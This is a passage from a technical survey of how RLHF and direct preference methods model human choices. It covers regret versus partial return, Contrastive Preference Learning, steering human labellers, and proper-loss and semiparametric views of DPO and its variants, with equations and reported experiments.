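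$$\text{regret}(\xi)=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2)-\text{regret}(\xi_1)\big).$$

If every action has only one possible outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel. Regret is then the value of the first state minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the last state.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and every step costs 1. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The first segment leaves three steps to go, for a total cost of 5, the lowest possible, so its regret is 0. The second leaves seven steps, for a total cost of 9, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time. *Contrastive Preference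 Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example in which only reaching the goal earns a reward, so both segments have a partial return of zero.

The two models also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the partial return is high. But buying the ticket was a bad bet, and it adds the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. A single response to a prompt meets these conditions if nothing follows it, which is why the derivation of DPO holds under either model. The regret model keeps the older model's hidden scalar reward and logistic link function, and changes only the quantity that goes into the link function. But it makes a stronger assumption about people, that they can tell good decisions from bad ones even when the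 consequences lie outside the segment.

### Which model fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while coins added 1 dollar and roadblocks subtracted 1. The team taught these amounts to people recruited online, had them drive the van, and then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

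Because the team had set the rewards, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret exactly. They scored each model on held-out choices by the average $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the recorded answer. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. Some of the error was unavoidable because people could answer "same", and neither model gives that answer its own probability.

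A second analysis looked at pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they took account of something that partial return omits. The game is a fair test of what the regret model requires of people, because the team designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was usually hard to work out.

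The team then used the human choices to learn rewards and computed the best policy for each learned reward. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The team had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch, the model's policies did worse than choosing moves at random.

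### Which model identifies the best policy

That failure has a theoretical explanation. Knox and colleagues proved that if a regret-based choice model generates unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, those comparisons contain enough information to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds even if people never make a mistake and nobody knows how strongly they discount the future. The proof relies on zero being the lowest possible regret, which means the segments that nothing beats are exactly those made up of best actions. A complete ranking therefore shows which actions are best in every state.

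Partial return can fail in three situations. The first arises when people answer without noise. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one either earns a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if the prize is 9. In both cases, someone who judges by partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. The answers show only the order of the outcomes, but which action is better depends on the size of the gaps between them. If the answers were noisy, their error rates would give some information about the gaps. Someone who judges by regret would prefer either outcome of the risky action to the safe action when the prize is 11, and the safe action to either risky outcome when the prize is 9.

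The second failure occurs when episodes can vary in length. As with single responses, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the predicted choices between equally long segments unchanged, but here it can change the best policy. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, the agent should hurry. Adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, so the agent should avoid the goal and keep walking. The extra comparisons in the delivery game addressed this problem by including segments that ended early.

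The third failure occurs when segments are only one step long. Each segment's partial return is then a single reward, so the comparisons contain no information about how much future rewards count, although this often affects which policy is best.

These results describe what a perfectly consistent labeller could convey under each model. The labeller's choices convey more under the regret model because it assumes the labeller already knows which actions are best, much as learning from demonstrations assumes a competent demonstrator. The guarantee does not apply to tasks that the labeller cannot solve even roughly.

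### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, systems that assume partial return must be learning something other than a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what they learn instead. In both choice models, each step has a score $g(s,a)$, and the probability of choosing one segment over another is the logistic function of the difference between their summed scores, so the training code is the same. If the choices came from partial return, the fitted $g$ approximates the reward. If they came from regret, it approximates the optimal advantage, and developers who pass it to a reinforcement learning algorithm are using an advantage as a reward.

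With an exact advantage function, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no policy can earn a total above 0, and a policy earns 0 only if it takes a best action every time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, and the discount factor no longer affects them. Learning also becomes easier, because the immediate score already reflects an action's delayed consequences. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward. But the reinforcement learning was unnecessary, since choosing the action with the highest $g$ would have been enough.

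Treating estimated advantages as rewards can produce the wrong behaviour if the best score in some states isn't 0. In the earlier example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Adding 1.5 to both numbers would fit comparisons of equally long segments just as well. Choosing the action with the highest score would still lead to the goal, but an algorithm that treats the scores as rewards would step forward and back forever, because each round trip earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

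Knox and colleagues found that such loops accounted for almost all the harm in their simulations. If at least one loop has a positive total, the learned policy never finishes the task, and if every loop has a negative total, the policy always finishes, even when continuing would be better. They compared the two ways of using $g$ in 1,080 runs. The resulting policies performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops correctly predicted which policy would do better.

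A partial remedy is to add dummy steps that earn nothing to the end of finished episodes, and to include these steps in the comparisons. This pushes the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The team suggest that partial return may have worked so well in practice because the mistake is harmless in many settings, but they warn against relying on this, because an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

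The same argument gives a new interpretation of how developers tune chat models, without requiring any change to the code. If the score that InstructGPT and similar systems learn for each response is a reward, two-stage training ignores the rest of the conversation, as if the discount factor were zero. The developers gave no reason for that choice, and comparisons of single responses could not have justified it. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes each response's effect on later turns, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct for the conversation as a whole. For instance, a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer.

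This reading makes the method more coherent, but it isn't evidence that labellers think ahead in this way. The human data came from a delivery game with known rewards and a visible map. Someone comparing two chatbot responses would have to imagine how the rest of each conversation might go. If developers start adding up learned scores over many turns, it will matter more whether those scores are rewards or advantages.

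### Contrastive Preference Learning

If the learned function is an advantage, it can be written in terms of the policy. Hejna and colleagues used this to derive Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which trains a policy directly on preferences between segments.

The derivation uses the same kind of entropy bonus as the one that underlies SimPO, so the agent earns $r(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each step, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy again has an exponential form, with the long-run value of an action in place of an immediate reward:

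$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

The values now include future entropy bonuses, and the denominator equals $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Dividing by it leaves

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The optimal advantage is therefore just a multiple of the optimal policy's log-probability. Substituting this into the regret model, with a discount factor $\gamma$, and choosing the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable gives the loss

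$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(\xi^+,\xi^-)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{\xi^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\xi^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the score of a segment is the logarithm of the product of its action probabilities. For example, if the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two actions in another segment probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the products are 0.4 and 0.2. The model therefore predicts that people prefer the first segment two-thirds of the time.

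The substitution works because CPL changes the choice model. In DPO, the normalising term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, but two robot segments may start and end in different states. When outcomes are deterministic and there is no discounting, a segment's partial return equals its total advantage plus the value of its first state minus the value of its last. Those state values do not generally cancel between segments, and the policy's log-probabilities do not provide them. The regret model's score does not include them. CPL therefore removes the reward model by assuming that people judge segments by regret instead of partial return, and it keeps the logistic curve.

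Inverse preference learning, which Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh had proposed earlier in 2023, keeps partial return. It learns the value of each action and computes the reward from it, as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. These rewards go into the usual partial-return formula. The method needs no separate reward network, but it still has to learn values as well as a policy.

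Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each segment is one action long, the segments start in the same state, and a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. They also prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if people follow the regret model and the data are unlimited. Even with little data, CPL learns a policy that is optimal for some reward, namely the policy's own scaled log-probabilities. The stray constant that caused endless loops cannot arise, because adding it to every log-probability in a state would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

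The entropy bonus slightly changes the meaning of regret. If a state offers two equally good actions, the optimal policy gives each a probability of one half, so each has an advantage of $-0.69\alpha$ instead of zero. CPL therefore predicts that people will mildly prefer a segment where the agent chose the only good option to a segment where it chose among several equally good options. The effect is small when $\alpha$ is small, but it isn't part of the model that Knox and colleagues tested on people.

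When data are limited, CPL, like DPO and IPO, can produce a policy that minimises the loss while mostly taking actions that nobody has judged. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1, a technique from An and colleagues' earlier direct method. Raising the probability of both segments then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to actions in the data.

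### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Hejna and colleagues trained policies until they succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes per task and cut them into segments of 64 steps. They based the labels on regret estimates from a separately trained expert policy that succeeded every time. For the dense datasets they compared every pair of 2,500 segments, and for the sparse ones they made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments.

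The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model under partial return and then runs reinforcement learning on the recorded data. When policies received the robot's state as numbers, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and dense comparisons improved its results further. (The paper's introduction gives the five-out-of-six figure for dense data instead.) When policies worked from images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one with dense comparisons, but the two were about equal on most tasks with sparse ones. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even though it collected 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

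These results show that CPL optimises well, but they cannot show that people judge by regret, because the labels were generated from regret. They also do not show that assuming partial return does much harm. With labels like these, P-IQL's reward model learns an approximate advantage, which in principle preserves the optimal policy and makes learning easier. CPL's lead is better evidence that training fewer components helps than that the regret model of choice is right.

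A smaller test used real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, 100 for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. Kim and colleagues had gathered those preferences for Preference Transformer, a method that first learns a transformer-based reward model. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
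| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest it lost because a single person had labelled the second dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. If so, the loss shows how assuming the wrong choice model can hurt performance, but they did not test this explanation. CPL was also only partly direct here, because there were so few preferences that the team first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs.

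Later work combines CPL with other assumptions about people. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train robot policies on comparisons of performance and on labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Their method, PRESA, learns from the comparisons using the version of CPL that has a reference policy, and from the safety labels using a loss modelled on KTO. It therefore assumes that people compare performance by regret and judge safety according to a prospect-theory curve. With both synthetic and human feedback, they report higher rewards and better safety than earlier methods, including methods that had access to the true rewards and costs.

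### Changing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow the model that the algorithm assumes, rather than look for a better model of people. They used the delivery game again and randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret.

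The researchers tried three kinds of intervention. The first displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it, which is possible only when the experimenters know the true reward. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The researchers also tested whether this training carried over to a new spaceship game with different rewards. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

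The table shows how often people chose the segment that the target model ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the steered group.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
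| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. Displaying regret and training people to use it also had significant effects, while the question about decision-making made no clear difference. The regret training did not carry over to the new game, possibly because of fatigue. After that game, people trained on regret reported more difficulty staying focused than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale).

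In a fifth experiment, with ten people per group, tunnels sent the van to random places. A segment's regret can then differ from the change in expected return, which also includes the effect of luck. Neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted people towards the model it targeted, and the one aimed at expected return shifted them towards regret instead.

In all four rows, regret matched the control groups' choices better than partial return did, which offers some support for the 2022 findings. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from simple grid games and Knox is an author of both studies. The later experiments are also small. Each person in the training and question experiments judged about 50 pairs, and the tests compared individual answers even though answers from the same person are not independent. The team excluded 33 of 60 people from the question experiment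 and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. In that training experiment, the team excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

Steering usually improved the learned policies as well. But in the original game, training people to use partial return led to worse policies than the control group's choices did, even though it made people's choices fit the model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the best policy.

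An obvious objection is that these interventions shape people's preferences instead of measuring them. The team reply that the interventions leave a person's underlying reward unchanged and affect only how the person turns it into a choice. They also cite work by Samantha D'Alonzo, Frauke Kreuter and team member Serena Booth that treats preference collection as survey design. On this view, no way of asking is neutral, and a plain question leaves each person to decide what it means. Someone can truthfully say that winning the lottery is better than losing and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. An experimenter can specify which of these judgements they want without distorting either one.

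The experiments can't fully test this reply, because the team told participants what the rewards were. When people bring their own values to a task, training might change those values, and nobody would have a true reward to check them against. After the first training experiment, participants taught to use regret rated how often they agreed with the rule at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for those taught to use partial return. These ratings suggest that training in regret helped people apply a standard they already accepted, while training in partial return led many to record choices they did not fully endorse.

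## Whether the choice model can be separated from the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steered people towards choosing the way a particular model assumes, which makes sense only if the algorithm depends on that model. Researchers disagree about whether it does. The logistic curve in DPO's loss came from the Bradley-Terry model, but it is also used in a standard loss for training classifiers, which can be justified without a theory of human choice.

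On one view, a direct method fits a choice model whose scores come from the policy's own probabilities. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing direct methods all have ties to the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) argues that assuming such a model makes a method statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data need not bring the policy closer to what people prefer. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposing view. It proves that a very wide range of losses is compatible with a very wide range of choice models, and concludes that developers can design a loss without considering the choice model. The proof holds, but this kind of compatibility does not guarantee that the trained policy reflects how often people choose each response.

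### Preference learning as density estimation

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, set out the first view in detail. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution, $p^*$, which gives every possible response a probability. The annotator chooses between two responses in proportion to those probabilities:

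$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log p^*$ as the score. A reward model that fits unlimited comparisons from such a person learns $\log p^*$, up to a constant. If $\log\pi$ is the score instead, fitting the comparisons makes the policy equal to $p^*$. On this view, preference learning is a form of density estimation, the statistical task of recovering a distribution from data.

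The same result holds for a larger family of annotators, whose choices follow

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\Omega(y_1)-\Omega(y_2)\big),\qquad \Omega(y)=f(y)\log p^*(y)+g(y),\qquad f(y)>0.$$

If the training loss uses the same $f$ and $g$, with $\pi$ in place of $p^*$, the best-fitting policy is again $p^*$. DPO's loss has this form, with $f=\beta$ and $g=-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO therefore recovers $p^*$ if annotators judge each response relative to how probable it was under the reference policy. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this could happen if people reward only improvements and discount the fluency that all the responses share. If annotators follow the simpler rule, DPO instead produces a blend:

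$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example of three responses, B beats A and C 73% of the time, A and C tie, and $\beta$ is 1. DPO's policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. Under the simple rule, the votes imply a preference distribution of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and DPO's policy differs from this because it mixes in the reference policy. Under the relative rule, the same votes imply 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, which DPO matches exactly. The training run is identical in both cases, so the assumption about people determines whether the resulting policy expresses their preferences or a compromise between those preferences and the reference policy.

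The choice of $f$ matters for text because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes long responses improbable. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. Under the simple rule, it preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time, although it would almost never have written a short sentence itself. With $f(y)=1/|y|$, which divides the log-probability by the length, the figure fell to 5%. SimPO also divides by length, so apart from its margin, its loss fits an annotator who corrects for length, although Meng and colleagues did not derive it from any such assumption.

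### What a wrong model of the annotator does

Dumoulin and colleagues also simulated what happens when the assumed annotator differs from the real one. In their example, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and the dataset doesn't record which. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

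A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are only three coffees, iced, lukewarm and hot, and equal numbers of iced-coffee and hot-coffee drinkers as annotators. Lukewarm beats iced when a hot-coffee drinker judges and beats hot when an iced-coffee drinker judges, so it wins half its comparisons with each. Iced and hot also split evenly. All three coffees get the same score, and a policy that matches the scores serves lukewarm coffee a third of the time. If a single annotator liked both iced and hot coffee, lukewarm would lose nearly every comparison. Replacing the logistic curve with another symmetric link function would not help, because an even split implies a score gap of zero under all of them.

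The same thing happened with language. The team adapted a model trained on sentences of many lengths to about 33,000 comparisons, half from a simulated annotator that favoured short sentences and half from one that favoured long ones. The adapted model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have. When the comparisons came from one annotator that liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The team separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had given which answer, but only by telling the model how many annotators there were, and the same approach failed on sentences.

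These experiments show that a direct method can fit its data as well as its assumptions allow and still produce something nobody wanted. Because the annotators are programs, the experiments don't measure how often real labellers depart from the choice model.

### Proper losses and the main theorem of "DPO Unchained"

Zhou and colleagues start from a theory of forecasting that the statistician Leonard Savage developed in 1971. A loss for probability forecasts is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. The log loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to what actually happens, averages 0.50 for a forecast of 80% and 0.57 for a forecast of 92%. Absolute error is not proper, because its average in this example is lowest for a forecast of 100%.

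DPO uses the log loss twice. It scores predicted choices with the log loss, and its KL penalty is the extra log loss from using the reference policy to forecast responses that really come from the trained policy. Zhou and colleagues allow other proper losses in both places and replace the Bradley-Terry model with a broader class. Their version of DPO has three components, which developers can choose independently:

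- **Response loss:** a proper loss for forecasts over all possible responses. It determines the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and hence how the method computes an implicit reward. The log loss gives the KL penalty and DPO's log-ratio.
- **Link function:** an increasing function $F$ that turns a difference in utility into the probability of a choice.
- **Choice loss:** a strictly proper loss for forecasts of which response a person will choose.

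They require the response loss to be proper because training often proceeds in rounds, and the policy from one round should be the best starting point for the next, whatever rewards the next round uses. In the general version, as in DPO, the normalising term cancels when the method compares two responses.

Write $\Delta$ for the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Training minimises the average of $\psi(-\Delta)$, where $\psi(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ in DPO. The main theorem states that for any strictly increasing $\psi$ and any strictly increasing $F$ with values between 0 and 1, there is a strictly proper choice loss $(\ell_0,\ell_1)$ such that

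$$\psi(z)=\ell_0\big(F(z)\big).$$

Here $\ell_1(q)$ is the loss for forecasting an event with probability $q$ when it happens, and $\ell_0(q)$ is the loss when it doesn't. The proof constructs the two halves in turn. It obtains $\ell_0$ by undoing the link, as $\ell_0(q)=\psi(F^{-1}(q))$. It then chooses $\ell_1$ to make the pair proper. Where the functions are smooth, the condition is

$$\ell_1'(q)=-\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ell_0'(q),$$

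which makes the expected loss lowest when $q$ is the true probability.

Zhou and colleagues say that the human choice model "vanishes" from the design of the algorithm because a suitable choice loss always exists. Developers need only choose $\psi$ and the response loss. The theorem doesn't require $\psi$ to be convex (curved upwards throughout), although nearly all losses in DPO's family are. The team trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for 200 steps with a non-convex loss. Models trained with three settings of this loss won 44.6%, 53.0% and 54.5% of comparisons with a model trained on an exponential loss. The team presents this as a toy experiment, and did not use DPO as the baseline.

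### Where DPO, ORPO, SimPO and IPO fit

The table shows how the framework describes four methods when each choice loss has its own matching link. The theorem allows other links too.

| Method | Score for each response | Choice loss | Matching link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio to the reference policy | Log loss | Logistic |
| ORPO | Log-odds | Log loss | Logistic |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | Log loss with a margin | Shifted logistic |
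| IPO | Log-ratio to the reference policy | Squared error | Straight line, cut off at 0 and 1 |

DPO is a very special case because it corresponds to the log loss. If there are more than two possible responses and the loss for each depends only on that response's own probability, the log loss is the only proper choice, up to scale and a constant. A method that replaces the KL penalty therefore needs a response loss that also depends on the probabilities of other responses. ORPO's log-odds come from one such loss, but the framework does not account for ORPO's supervised term. It also does not cover f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence more directly.

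For SimPO, the framework justifies two features that Çağatan and Akgün called empirical additions. Dividing a response's log-probability by its length gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and that mean is the single probability closest to all of them in KL divergence. The margin $\gamma$ is also allowed, because adding a constant to one half of a proper loss leaves the loss proper.

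IPO fits less well because its loss rises again once the gap passes its target, whereas the loss that corresponds to squared error only stops falling there. The main theorem covers only losses that keep falling as the gap grows, so it doesn't cover IPO, even though Zhou and colleagues include IPO in their table of variants. The limits on the gap that made IPO attractive for unanimous votes therefore also put it outside the theorem.

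### Abstention

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1, so the model doesn't allow for people declining to choose. Zhou and colleagues allow the sum to be smaller and treat the remainder as the probability of abstaining. They adapt axioms from mathematical psychology, mainly those of Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne (1974). The original axioms required a continuous range of options, which a finite set of responses cannot provide, so they fill the gaps with lotteries, in which a random draw decides which of two responses the person sees.

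One axiom is that people never abstain between two copies of the same response. Another says that if A beats B by at least as much as D beats E, and B beats C by at least as much as E beats F, then A must beat C by at least as much as D beats F. From these and two further axioms about abstention, they prove that choices must have the form

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=F\big(u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big),\qquad F(z)+F(-z)\le 1,$$

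where $u$ gives each response a single utility.

The formula allows abstention only between responses of different utility, because the axiom about identical copies makes $F(0)$ equal to one half. For those pairs, the abstention rate depends only on the size of the utility gap. Zhou and colleagues include abstention because people may decline to choose between responses that are good in different ways, but the formula cannot represent this. The training loss also has no term for an abstention, since each data point needs a winner.

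SimPO's margin raises a related problem. When $\gamma$ is 1, the chances of winning for two equally good responses add up to only 54%. In the framework, the remaining 46% is abstention, but the shifted link would then imply that people abstain 46% of the time when choosing between identical copies, which violates the axiom. Using an ordinary logistic link, which the main theorem also pairs with SimPO's loss, avoids this problem, but the margin then no longer describes abstention.

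### What remains of the choice model

Whatever link function a developer chooses, the probability of a choice still depends on a difference in utility. Each response has a single utility for a given prompt, so preferences cannot form a cycle, although they can in the pairwise models used in Nash learning. Regret-based methods change what the utility measures but still use a difference in utility.

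The framework does drop a numerical constraint. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 94% of the time. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal link, gives 95%. A linear link, in which the probability is $(1+z)/2$ up to a maximum of 1, gives 100%. The broader class requires only that A beat C more than 80% of the time.

### A pair that wins 80% of the time

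Zhou and colleagues give no numerical example, so this calculation is an independent check on the scope of their theorem. Suppose that people prefer A to B 80% of the time and never abstain. The utility gap that reproduces this rate depends on the link function. The table includes other win rates for comparison.

| Win rate | Logistic link | Normal link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
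| 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 0.98 |

Now train with DPO's logistic loss. The expected loss on this pair is

$$0.8\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big)+0.2\log\big(1+e^{\Delta}\big),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta=1.39$. No link other than the logistic appears in this expression, so declaring that people follow a normal link does not change the result. But a normal link turns a gap of 1.39 into a predicted win rate of 92%, and the linear link turns it into 100%. The theorem says that the logistic loss is compatible with both links, yet under either of them the trained policy implies the wrong rate.

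The proof shows why there is no contradiction. For the normal link, it constructs a proper choice loss with two different halves, and training with both would give the correct gap of 0.84. Actual training uses only $\psi$, with a loss of $\psi(-\Delta)$ when A wins and $\psi(\Delta)$ when B wins, so the second half of the proper loss is never used. This is equivalent to training with the full proper loss only if that loss is symmetric, meaning $\ell_1(q)=\ell_0(1-q)$. Among links without abstention, only the logistic makes the constructed loss symmetric when $\psi$ is DPO's loss.

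Zhou and colleagues write that "everything works properly" for all the choice models they cover. This is true in the sense that each model has a suitable proper loss, but it does not mean that training recovers people's true choice probabilities under each one. DPO recovers them when people follow the logistic link, the assumption the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

The error affects the policy as well as its interpretation. Suppose that A and B are the only responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ is 1. DPO then gives A a probability of 80%. The policy that maximises the penalised objective would give A 70% if people followed the normal link, and 65% if they followed the linear link.

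Changing $\beta$ can correct much of this, because it rescales every gap by the same factor. The logistic gaps in the table are 1.6 times the normal ones at a win rate of 60%, 1.65 times at 80% and 2.0 times at 99%. Someone who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error will therefore barely notice the difference between the logistic and normal links except on nearly unanimous pairs. The linear link is harder to imitate, because the ratio of logistic to linear gaps rises from 2.0 to 4.7 over the same win rates.

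### Learning the link from the data

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that choices depend on a difference in reward through an unknown increasing curve, called the link. He describes DPO as the special case in which the developer assumes a logistic link. His methods learn the policy without specifying the link.

One method, PSPO, finds the increasing curve that best explains the choices for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the best overall fit. OSPO estimates the curve by regression, using the gap in implicit reward between two responses to predict how often people choose each one. RSPO doesn't estimate a curve and requires only that larger gaps go with more frequent wins. Isolated pairs are not enough to learn the curve, because an 80% win rate is consistent with any positive gap. Comparisons among three responses provide more information,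 because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The scale of the rewards remains unknown, so Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy, which makes the scale irrelevant.

He tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, training on 1,000 comparisons and repeating the experiment 1,000 times. The true link started as a logistic curve and became progressively flatter in the middle. With the logistic curve, the better action won 88% of the time when the reward gap was 0.5. With the flattest curve, it won 51% of the time at the same gap, though large gaps still produced clear majorities. DPO did well with the logistic link, but its reward fell as the link changed. RSPO's reward also fell, because in practice it uses a logistic approximation. PSPO's reward started lower than the others' but stayed roughly level, and OSPO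 did best throughout.

Every link function in this test increases with the difference in reward, as Zhou and colleagues require, and the loss that failed was the ordinary DPO loss. The result is therefore direct evidence that a mismatch between loss and link can produce a worse policy. However, the distortion was severe, and nobody has shown that human choices between chatbot responses follow such a curve. Kallus's methods do not assume a particular link, but they still assume a scalar reward and, like the theorem, exclude cyclic preferences.

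### Losses without an implicit reward

Another way to avoid DPO's derivation is to drop the implicit reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proposes two losses, together called EXPO, designed from the behaviour the policy should have. It argues for them with two theorems about losses that depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, where each score is an increasing function of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This family includes DPO, IPO, f-DPO and the hinge loss of Tang and colleagues.

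The preservation theorem concerns a reference policy that is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Under mild conditions, any loss in the family that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make it worse on the ideal ones. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and the reference policy already produces them in the ratio 4 to 1. The difference in scores starts at zero for every pair, so the initial loss is the same whether or not the ratio is already right. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO multiplies the odds by 4 again and ends at 16 to 1. This is a case of the blend that Dumoulin and colleagues derived, with the reference policy equal to the preference distribution.

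Under the interpolation theorem, no loss in the family can move smoothly from the reference policy to one that matches the preference distribution as the penalty for leaving the reference policy weakens. DPO and IPO instead approach a policy that always gives the single best response. In a test with an ideal distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 over three responses, DPO, IPO and a version of f-DPO produced only the first response when the penalty was very small, whereas EXPO came close to the ideal distribution.

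One EXPO loss adds a term for preferences to a penalty for giving low probability to the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

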